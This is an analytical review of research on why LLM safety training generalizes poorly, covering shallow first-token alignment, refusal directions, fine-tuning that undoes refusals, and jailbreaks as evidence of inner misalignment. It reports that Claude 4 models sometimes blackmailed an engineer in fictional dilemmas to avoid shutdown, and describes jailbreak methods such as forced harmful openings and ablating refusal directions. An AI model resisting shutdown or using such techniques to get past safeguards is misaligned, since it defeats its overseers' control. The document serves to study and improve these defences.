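"Safety training doesn't generalize" can mean that the training data missed the kind of input a jailbreak uses, that the model learned a narrower rule than its developer intended, or that it learned the intended rule but another goal overrode it. Surveys often don't distinguish these explanations, although each requires a different test and remedy.

To test for missing safety data, researchers need a model whose safety data they can inspect, or one they train themselves. They check whether the data include the kind of input in question, add examples if not, and count how many it takes before the model refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three small open models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. The safety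 data plausibly contained little or no Yoruba, but other explanations would also predict high rates. Researchers could distinguish between them only by inspecting the data or training the models in Yoruba.

A narrower rule shows up when researchers train on some families of attack and test on one they held out. Let $a$ be the held-out family's success rate before training, $a_{\text{others}}$ its rate after training on the other families only, and $a_{\text{all}}$ its rate after training on every family, including this one. The share of the possible improvement that carried over is

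$$G = \frac{a - a_{\text{others}}}{a - a_{\text{all}}}.$$

Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at first, 65% after training on the other attack families, and 20% after training on all families, including its own. Then $G = 15/60 = 0.25$, so a quarter of the improvement came from training on the other families and the rest required examples of the attack itself.

A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 1 on this test, so researchers also need to include harmless requests in the same disguises, like the one Claude v1.3 failed on. The result depends, too, on how different the held-out family is from the families used in training. Training on one simple cipher and testing on another is a much easier test than training on ciphers and testing on long conversations.

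If a jailbreak works because another goal overrode safety training, the model should recognize the harm and comply anyway. Researchers can test this by keeping the request and its disguise fixed and varying only the competing instruction, as Wei and colleagues did when they inverted their rules. They can also ask the model, in the same disguise, whether the request is harmful. A model that correctly says yes but still answers the request doesn't lack that knowledge. This result is only suggestive, because a model may recognize harm when asked about it but fail to consider it during another task.

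Missing data and a narrow rule are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a model that had learned the intended rule wouldn't need examples of every kind of input. In practice, they differ in what fixes the failure. If only adding examples of the missing kind works, the problem was missing data. If better training on the kinds already covered also works, the model could have learned the wider rule from data like what it already had.

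### Evidence that refusals stay narrow

Researchers have run a version of the held-out test with language games, which disguise words by a rule, as Pig Latin does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B to be safe on a set of invented games, and it still failed to recognize harmful content in other games. This is direct evidence that the model learned a narrower rule, because it had seen many examples of disguised requests and the new games differed only in the disguise. But the researchers tested only one older model this way, and they added the safety training themselves. The games also jailbroke GPT-4o in 93% of attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83%, though both models are now old.

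*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* is weaker evidence than its abstract suggests. Shida, Imai and Kansa attacked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with three techniques: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own reply. They report a success rate of 14.3% for individual techniques and 71.4% for all three combined, and conclude that the model had learned to handle each technique but not the combination.

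The percentages count categories of harm, so the rise is from one of seven categories to five. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. The more serious problem is that only one technique, the contrasting table, has results on its own. The table and the self-rating demand together succeeded in five categories, as many as all three techniques combined. The self-rating demand might have done nearly as well alone. If so, the model hadn't learned to handle each technique, and the success of the combination shows little about generalization.

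The cause is also uncertain. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* presents the result as support for mismatched generalization, but the contrasting table works by making the request look educational, which the same paper gives as an example of competing objectives.

Shida and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, a method in which the model reasons about whether a request is safe before it answers. In principle, this should help the model apply a narrow rule to a disguise it has never seen. Shida and colleagues argue that a complicated task leaves the model less reasoning for safety. They could have tested this by giving the model equally complicated tasks without the persuasive framing, or by comparing it with a similar model trained without deliberative alignment. Their result shows that the method doesn't stop every attack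 on one fairly small model, but it doesn't show how much the method helps.

### Evidence that better training carries over

The most informative experiment on this question concerns harmful actions that models take on their own, not jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took such actions in fictional dilemmas, for example blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, while the dilemmas had the model using tools as an agent.

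They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and the reasons for it | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
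| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second and third rows cover the same kind of situation and show the same decision. They differ mostly in whether the reply explains the decision, so missing data can't account for the gap between 15% and 3%. The last row is more surprising, because the advice was plain chat, with no tools and no dilemma for the model itself, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also gave better results on a broader automated audit. So although Kutasov and colleagues diagnosed a gap in coverage, they could largely fix the problem without covering the missing kind of situation.

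The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

In the same work, training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Survey writers should check whether a developer trained on similar dilemmas before citing a near-zero misbehavior score as proof of generalization.

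How far this applies to refusals is an open question. A jailbreaker can try thousands of wordings to find one that works, while nobody does this in the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak, but not for blackmail, which they see as a symptom of something broader. Someone who sees jailbreaks as a failure of safety training would reply that a specific jailbreak can be a symptom too. A good test would be to repeat their comparison with refusals, training one model on bare refusals and another on refusals with reasons, then attacking both with a family of jailbreaks that neither had seen.

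In 2023, Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to build in human values from pretraining onward, and Anthropic researchers have since tried something close to this. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well before its chat training, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly trained models on documents discussing the developer's specification of good behavior. Two models given identical alignment training afterward could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The same examples are evidently compatible with more than one rule, and what a model learned earlier helps determine which rule it learns from them. This is good evidence that a model can learn a narrow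 rule even from good examples, and that developers can make that less likely.

Some evidence is closer to jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents devise training methods for ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks can measure. The paper names compliance with jailbreaks as an example of such failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable.

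These results count against the broad claim that fixes never carry over. They are less decisive for jailbreaks, because a new benchmark can contain much the same attacks as the old ones. A held-out-family test would need a benchmark with a kind of attack that was absent from training.

### What developers say about generalization

People at Anthropic and OpenAI still describe generalization as a serious problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, in an essay quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. He worries that smarter machines will work in settings less and less like their training,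 where the values they learned may not carry over.

Both statements deserve some weight because Lindsey and Pachocki see training results that outsiders don't. But Lindsey is writing about character and Pachocki about future machines in unfamiliar settings, and neither reports how often a model refuses a disguised request. A survey can fairly cite them to show that developers take the problem seriously. The language-game experiment is much better evidence for the claim that *refusals* generalize poorly, even though it tested only one model.

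## Testing the claim that refusal training is shallow

A common explanation for why refusals generalize poorly is that refusal training is shallow. Surveys use "shallow" for at least three different findings, each of which needs its own evidence: that training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, that refusals depend on a small part of the model's internal activity, and that a little further training undoes them.

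| What "shallow" can mean | How to test it | Comparison the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed only the first few tokens | Compare the trained and base models' predictions at each position, then force a harmful opening and see whether the model recovers | The base model with the same forced opening |
| Refusal depends on a small part of the internal activity | Remove or boost that part and see whether refusals change | Removing a random part of the same size |
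| A little more training undoes it | Train the model further and measure refusals again | How quickly the same training undoes other learned habits |

A model can be shallow in one of these ways but not the others, so a survey should specify which one it means. For instance, Xu and colleagues' call to move beyond shallow alignment concerns only the first few tokens.

### The first few tokens of a reply

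The evidence about first tokens comes mainly from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters with the base models, which had only been through pretraining. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in an answer, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed. The measure is the KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to limit a model's drift:

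$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. If the two models make the same prediction, $D_k$ is zero.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one leading to a refusal and one to an answer. At the first position, the trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence, in units called nats, is

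$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.10} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 1.99.$$

Further into the harmful answer, the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50:

$$0.52 \ln\frac{0.52}{0.50} + 0.48 \ln\frac{0.48}{0.50} \approx 0.0008.$$

The first number is about 2,500 times the second. In this example, training has changed how the model starts a reply but has barely changed how it would continue a harmful one. Qi and colleagues found the same general pattern in both real models, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later.

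A high divergence doesn't by itself mean that a model is safer. Raising the refusal probability from 0.50 to 0.95 or lowering it to 0.05 gives the same divergence of 0.49 nats. Qi and colleagues make this point in the 2025 conference version, and they also tested how the models behave.

In one test, they wrote the first few words of a refusal for the base models. Without this help, base Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests and base Gemma to 85.4%. With it, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the wording. The base models had evidently learned from pretraining that text which starts as a refusal usually goes on as one. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making those first words likely. (The 2024 version claims that one such opening makes a base model as safe as a trained one. That is a slight exaggeration, since base Llama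 still gave harmful replies 5.4% of the time with that opening, and trained Llama never did.)

The reverse test forced the trained models to begin with part of a harmful answer, which is easy for anyone who runs an open model. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. That is still below the 68.6% for base Llama with no forced opening. Some of the training's effect probably survives past the opening, though a fair comparison would give the base model the same 40 tokens.

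### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on "safety recovery examples", in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They used 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

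| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varying the sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

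This is good evidence that the first few tokens matter, because the training changed what the model does after them and three kinds of attack became less effective. One of these, greedy coordinate gradient, usually searches for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, so a model that recovers from such openings should resist it. The attack still worked almost one time in five, so either the model did not always recover or the attack also exploits something else.

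Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their idea doesn't explain every vulnerability and that adaptive attacks might defeat their remedy. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defenses but not sufficient.

### Why the change stops early

Qi and colleagues think refusal training is shallow because it includes few replies with harmful openings. People who write example replies have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores replies that the language model generates. Once those replies nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would do after a harmful opening.

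Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns a similar idea into a proof. Let $h_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young shows that the training signal for reducing harm at position $t$ is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big].$$

Training adjusts the choice of a token only to the extent that the choice affects how harmful the reply will be. If the first five tokens fully determine the harm, every possible sixth token has the same $h_6$, so the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing at that position. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard training objective, so training longer or optimizing better wouldn't deepen it.

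The result holds exactly only when the early tokens fully determine whether the response is harmful. Real models sometimes begin to help and then stop, as Llama-2-7B-Chat often did. Under Young's formulas, later positions can then receive a weak training signal.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose that later tokens are too easy to predict. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already finish it, so training has few errors to correct. They tested this on two base Llama models and found that the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. Their proof assumes that the model becomes nearly certain of each token, but the measured probabilities were closer to 0.5. They accept that this supports only a weaker version of the assumption.

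Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) that the training signal weakens over the course of a reply. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from more positions than those behind later tokens.

Bach and colleagues look for places where training was incomplete by finding "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does. These tokens are a questionable indicator. Probabilities add up to one, so whenever two models differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model, even if the training was thorough. Bach and colleagues also counted more of these tokens at the start of harmful replies (about 45) than later (about 35), although training had changed the model most at the start. Most of the base-favored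 tokens were punctuation and formatting.

All of these explanations predict the pattern that Qi and colleagues measured, and all suggest training the model on positions deep inside a harmful reply. The success of that training therefore can't show which explanation is right.

### Attempts to make safety reach further

Bach and colleagues trained models to suppress tokens that the base model favors in harmful answers. Success rates for forced openings fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. They report reductions of 96–98% in their introduction, but only the Llama-2 result falls in that range, and the other three reductions are between 48% and 84%.

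On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues' simpler recovery examples did nearly as well in the same tests, leaving an attack success rate of 0.8%. Bach and colleagues also report that their training made Qwen3-8B reason about safety more often, and suggest that this reasoning prevents harmful replies. But after training, replies with such reasoning were safe only slightly more often than those without it (85% versus 82%).

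*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) gives a success rate of 6.74% for forced openings on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its training method reduced to 1.86%. The gap between 6.74% and the 96.1% for Qwen3-8B does not show that the smaller model was far safer, because Bach and colleagues used long openings tailored to each request for their main tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 47.5% with four-token openings and 90.1% with the long ones. A survey that quotes a success rate for forced openings should therefore also give the length and content of the openings.

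*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures depth more directly, by how strongly a model suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Training in stages raised average suppression at token positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The models also became more resistant to attacks that force the opening words of a reply.

Lyu and colleagues asked whether depth is the right goal. They forced the model to begin a refusal, then inserted harmful text partway through it. Because the response had started safely, training that protects only the opening shouldn't help. The table shows success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of extra training, with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

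| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75%–84% | 77%–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4%–21% | 18%–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text anywhere in a refusal | 7%–21% | 3%–6% |

The first row is a useful check on Qi and colleagues' result. More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to attack, so the model must learn something from recovery examples that it doesn't learn from ordinary refusals.

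Lyu and colleagues say that recovery from a harmful start "transfers poorly" to the other attack, but this seems too harsh. For 25-token passages, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time after training on plain refusals, 18.4% after training on harmful starts, and 2.7% after training on harmful text anywhere. Training on harmful starts therefore achieved $(76.6 - 18.4)/(76.6 - 2.7) \approx 0.79$ of the improvement that came from training on harmful text anywhere. For 100-token passages, the share was about 0.64. The two attacks are closely related, though, so this doesn't show that the training would help against ciphers or long conversations.

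The experiment also exposes a problem with Young's remedy, which penalizes the model whenever it fails to produce a "recovery token", such as the first word of an apology, after a harmful passage. In the idealized analysis, a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of such a token by $e^\beta$, so $\beta = 5$ raises a 1% chance of producing one to about 60%. But Lyu and colleagues show that a model can write many words of a refusal and still continue with harmful text, so a model that produces a recovery token may not recover.

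*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps safety early in the output. Its model first writes an assessment of the request and commits to a decision, then replies. The model's divergence from an unaligned version is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision, and fades afterward, so by the usual measure its alignment also stops early. The design still makes sense if the decision is sound and the model sticks to it. Overwriting the decision could make the replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who could write that part would still have some control. The paper also reports that training made the replies themselves more resistant.

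### What happens inside the model

Forced openings work even when a model has detected that the request is harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a forced agreeable opening cut refusals from 100 of 100 harmful requests to 3. The probe still rated as clearly harmful the requests that the model answered. Kwon acknowledges that this is partly built into the method, because the probe measures activity before the reply begins, when the forced opening can't affect it. But it does mean that missing the harm wasn't why the model complied.

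Kwon then added the signal for harm back into the model's activity during the reply. Adding it over the first half restored refusals in 42% of cases, compared with 9% when it was added over the first token alone and 6% over the second half, even at double strength. Whether the model refuses therefore seems to depend on an early stretch of several tokens. But these replies had only 18 generated tokens after the forced opening, so the second half was still near the start by the standards of Qi and colleagues.

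In a base model with no safety training, Kwon blocked the early reply from drawing on the forced opening. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while an equally large block elsewhere had no effect. The opening's influence thus seems to come mostly from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. In the Qwen models, refusal was shallow in that it was decided early in the reply, but Kwon found no single component that controlled the decision. Kwon worked mostly with small models, though forced openings also greatly reduced refusals in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

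Two other papers also report that a model's recognition of harm outlasts its refusal. *J-Anchor* (2026) reports that refusal weakens faster than recognition as forced text accumulates. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that recognition grows stronger deeper into a harmful reply, but shows up clearly only when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. For this attack, teaching a model to act on the harm it already recognizes may therefore help more than teaching it more about what is harmful.

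### How much of the model controls refusal

The claim that refusal depends on a small part of the model rests largely on work by Arditi and colleagues from 2024. At each token, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, $x$. Researchers average this activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, take the difference, and scale it to length one. This gives a "refusal direction", $r$. They can then remove it from the activity:

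$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

With the direction removed, models refuse far fewer harmful requests. With more of it added, they also refuse harmless ones.

Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal in every model tested, and these regions had up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical.

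Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a single direction can therefore be enough to switch off safety refusals, even if that direction doesn't contain everything the model has learned about refusing.

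A small control point shows that refusals are "shallow" in the sense of being fragile against someone who can reach it. It doesn't show that the model has a crude idea of harm, just as a single main valve doesn't show that a building has little plumbing. Someone with only a chat window also can't remove a direction from the model's activity.

Earlier work had found that disabling a few thousand neurons could remove a model's safety behavior with little effect on its other abilities. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to make refusal less concentrated by gradually disabling such neurons while training models to stay safe without them. Afterward, an attacker who disabled three times as many neurons as before had little success. Removing a single refusal direction was also much less effective, and the models resisted ordinary jailbreaks better even though the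 training included no examples of them. The concentration of refusal may therefore contribute to jailbreaks, though some of the improvement could come from the extra safety training.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of alignment that only adjusts the model's final choice of token. They found that this part accounts for much of alignment, especially in safety tasks, but not all of it, which is a more careful conclusion than "alignment is superficial". Their finding concerns how close a change is to the model's output, rather than where it falls in a reply.

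### Different jailbreaks, different features

If all jailbreaks exploited the same weakness, a detector trained on some of them should recognize the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests on five open models. They trained probes to predict from a model's activity at the end of the prompt whether an attack would succeed. When tested on the same attack methods used in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

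They then held out one of the ten most successful attack methods at a time. Average accuracy on the unseen method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for the Ministral model were an exception and carried over better. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt. They also used the probes to alter the models' activity, which raised or lowered the rate of harmful replies, so at least some of the features affect behavior.

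Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, similarly found that seven families of attack occupied different regions of Llama-3.1-8B's activity, but they say their plots can't show whether the attacks also share a direction.

These results are evidence against a single cause in the prompt, and so against any survey that explains all jailbreaks by one flaw. They are weaker evidence against Qi and colleagues' account, because Kirch and colleagues measured the model's activity before the reply began. Different prompts could still lead to the same weak point, an opening to the reply that the model can't recover from. Running the same 35 attacks on a model before and after recovery training could test this. Attacks that worked equally well after the training would need another explanation.

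### How easily further training undoes refusals

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers and tested it during training. The share of its replies that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Its predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

They then repeated the training with a constraint that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original safety-trained model. After the full training, the harmful reply rate was 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. On Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is good evidence that, in these two models, the vulnerability to further training is connected to the concentration of safety training's effects in the first few tokens. A company that offers fine-tuning could use the constraint, but someone who has downloaded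 the model can leave it out.

The two weaknesses don't always occur together, though. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, which extended the effect of refusal training further into the reply, but training on harmful examples could still undo that effect almost as easily.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but the size of the effect varies. After Qi and colleagues trained the models to summarize conversations, Llama's harmful reply rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. A survey that says harmless fine-tuning undoes safety training should therefore name the model and the task. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also describes the damage as unpredictable. It argues that alignment is concentrated in a small part of the space of possible parameter changes, and that ordinary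 training drifts into this part even when it starts out avoiding it. If so, spreading safety more widely might make it last longer, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not study fine-tuning attacks.

None of these results shows that safety is *unusually* easy to undo. To show that, researchers would need to train a similar model out of some other habit, such as always answering in complete sentences, and compare how many updates it takes to remove each habit.

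### What a successful jailbreak leaves open

A model's refusals can be deep but narrow. For example, a model might learn to refuse harmful requests in English at any point in its reply, so that it stops and refuses even when forced halfway into a harmful answer. If it never learned to refuse in Zulu, a translated request would still get through, which is a case of mismatched generalization. Refusals can also be broad but shallow, as when a model refuses in every language but only at the start of a reply, so that a forced opening defeats it.

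Suppose one model complies with harmful requests translated into Zulu, and another complies when its answer is forced to begin with a harmful opening. Both can be jailbroken, but training on English examples of recovering from a harmful opening might not help the first, and training on examples in Zulu might not help the second. A success rate for translated requests therefore can't show that a model's alignment is shallow. A success rate for forced openings is better evidence, particularly when researchers also vary the length of the opening and compare the model with its base version.

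*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) infers from the success of many jailbreak techniques only that some models' alignment might be superficial. This caution is justified because the paper also considers that a model may have learned its safety goals incompletely or that following instructions may have overridden them.

### From a measurement to a general claim

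Writers often broaden the claim when they repeat it. Qi and colleagues measured where two fairly small models differed from their base versions. The background section of *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) restates the first-token finding as a claim that alignment is often superficial. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) says that nearly all recent jailbreaks exploit this weakness, although Qi and colleagues expressly say that it doesn't explain every vulnerability.

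*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper about adding safety to pretraining, makes the strongest claim. Its literature review concludes that alignment after pretraining is "fundamentally shallow", citing the first-token result, the small number of neurons involved in safety, the single refusal direction, and the ease of undoing alignment with ten harmful examples. These findings involve all three meanings of "shallow", but the review treats them as evidence of one property. It also cites experiments in which planted hidden behaviors survived safety training. Those experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a behavior, which is a different problem from safety training being easy to undo.

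Full surveys can also cite jailbreaks as a sign that safety finetuning is superficial without distinguishing between types of attack. Anwar and colleagues' summary table, for instance, does not separate attacks that force the opening words of a model's reply from those that use an unfamiliar language.

The first-token result shows only that safety training in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B mostly changed the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests, and that training Llama on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal made it harder to jailbreak. Extending the result to the leading commercial models would require new measurements on both the base and trained versions, which outsiders generally can't make.

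## How far jailbreaks support claims about alignment

Surveys often infer from successful jailbreaks that a model isn't aligned. Whether that inference is fair depends on what "aligned" means, and writers on jailbreaks use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

In Yi and colleagues' survey, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give replies that violate a usage policy, so "aligned" in effect means complying with the policy. Schwinn and colleagues write about "adversarial alignment", which means complying even when someone is working hard to prevent it. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, so calling a system aligned in their sense is a claim about its goals.

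A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests complies with its policy very well, but it isn't robust if an attacker can get an answer by trying a thousand rewordings. We can't infer much about the model's goals from either fact. A model that refuses every message would be perfectly robust whatever its goals were, and a model with good goals could still be tricked, as a well-meaning person can be by a con artist.

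Trouble starts when the meaning changes partway through an argument:

1. A jailbreak got the model to answer a question about nerve agents, so the model isn't aligned.
2. An AI that isn't aligned pursues goals its developer didn't intend.
3. So this model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

The first line is true if "aligned" means robust, and the second if it means having the intended goals. No single meaning makes both true, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The change in meaning is easy to miss in a survey, where the first line might be in the introduction and the second in the discussion 30 pages later. The same mistake can also make a model look better than it is, as when a survey calls it "better aligned" because a new filter lowered the attack success rate. A reader can check for this by replacing "aligned" with "policy-compliant", "robust" or "having the intended goals" wherever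 it appears and seeing whether the argument still holds.

### From jailbreaks to inner misalignment

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a LessWrong post, argues for a conclusion about goals without relying on this ambiguity. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well has learned a different objective from the intended one, which shows when conditions change. In outer misalignment, the training itself rewards the wrong thing.

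The post classifies jailbreaks as goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a rule that produces the right behavior in training but isn't the intended one. For example, a delivery robot trained in a building where the mailroom is at the end of the corridor might learn to go to the end of the corridor rather than to the mailroom. In a building where the mailroom is elsewhere, it would travel to the end of the corridor just as competently but deliver the mail to the wrong room.

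The post's target is "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because the training data are full of them. If so, a rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest to learn. The post considers only blatant requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and argues from four premises:

- The model knows that the request is harmful.
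- The training signal was clear, since no annotator marked such an answer as good.
- Companies had strong commercial, legal and reputational reasons to fix the problem.
- Cheap variations still work, such as translating the request, encoding it or putting it in the past tense.

It concludes that the model learned narrow patterns instead of the rule, so it refuses the kinds of request seen in training but not others that the rule covers.

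The premise that the model knows a request is harmful is better supported for some attacks than for others. It fits forced openings, where Kwon's probe still detected harm in requests that the model went on to answer. It holds less well for the language games, because the model in that experiment failed to recognize harmful content in games it hadn't trained on. When a model doesn't recognize the harm, its compliance is weak evidence of how it would act if it did.

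The premise about training is correct about the labels, but developers also reward models for following instructions. When a jailbreak makes following instructions conflict with safety, the model may be pursuing a goal that training rewarded but giving it the wrong priority, which is closer to outer misalignment. So of the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed, mismatched generalization supports the post's conclusion better than competing objectives does.

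The premise about incentives is meant to rule out lack of effort as an explanation for jailbreaks. But companies also lose customers if their models refuse too much, and the UK AI Security Institute found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how hard a company works on them. A jailbreak of a product whose developer made little effort is weak evidence that the rule is hard to teach.

The last premise was clearly true of the models in the older experiments. It is less true of today's best-defended products, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though much of the improvement may come from their filters. The post argues that even solving jailbreaks, after years of trial and error, would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

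The argument succeeds against a strong form of alignment by default, the view that a capable model learns a simple value and then applies it everywhere. It doesn't establish what the model learned instead. One candidate is "be helpful unless the message resembles the harmful ones from training". If we count that as an objective, the model is inwardly misaligned. But people who worry about inner misalignment usually fear that an AI will pursue an unintended aim on its own initiative, whereas a jailbroken chatbot typically answers the question and stops.

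### The argument that jailbreaks are misuse

People who regard jailbreaks as misuse deny that they reveal anything about the model's aims. On this view, a user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb has misused a tool, and the chatbot hasn't sought anything its operators didn't intend, just as a kitchen knife isn't misaligned when someone stabs a person with it. If being talked into acting against one's values counted as misalignment, most people would be misaligned too, since salespeople and politicians regularly talk them into it.

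The misuse argument also challenges the premise about incentives. In early 2023, OpenAI may mainly have wanted to keep embarrassing text out of ordinary conversations. It had less reason to care about text that a user could get only through a long series of strange prompts, because the user was clearly responsible.

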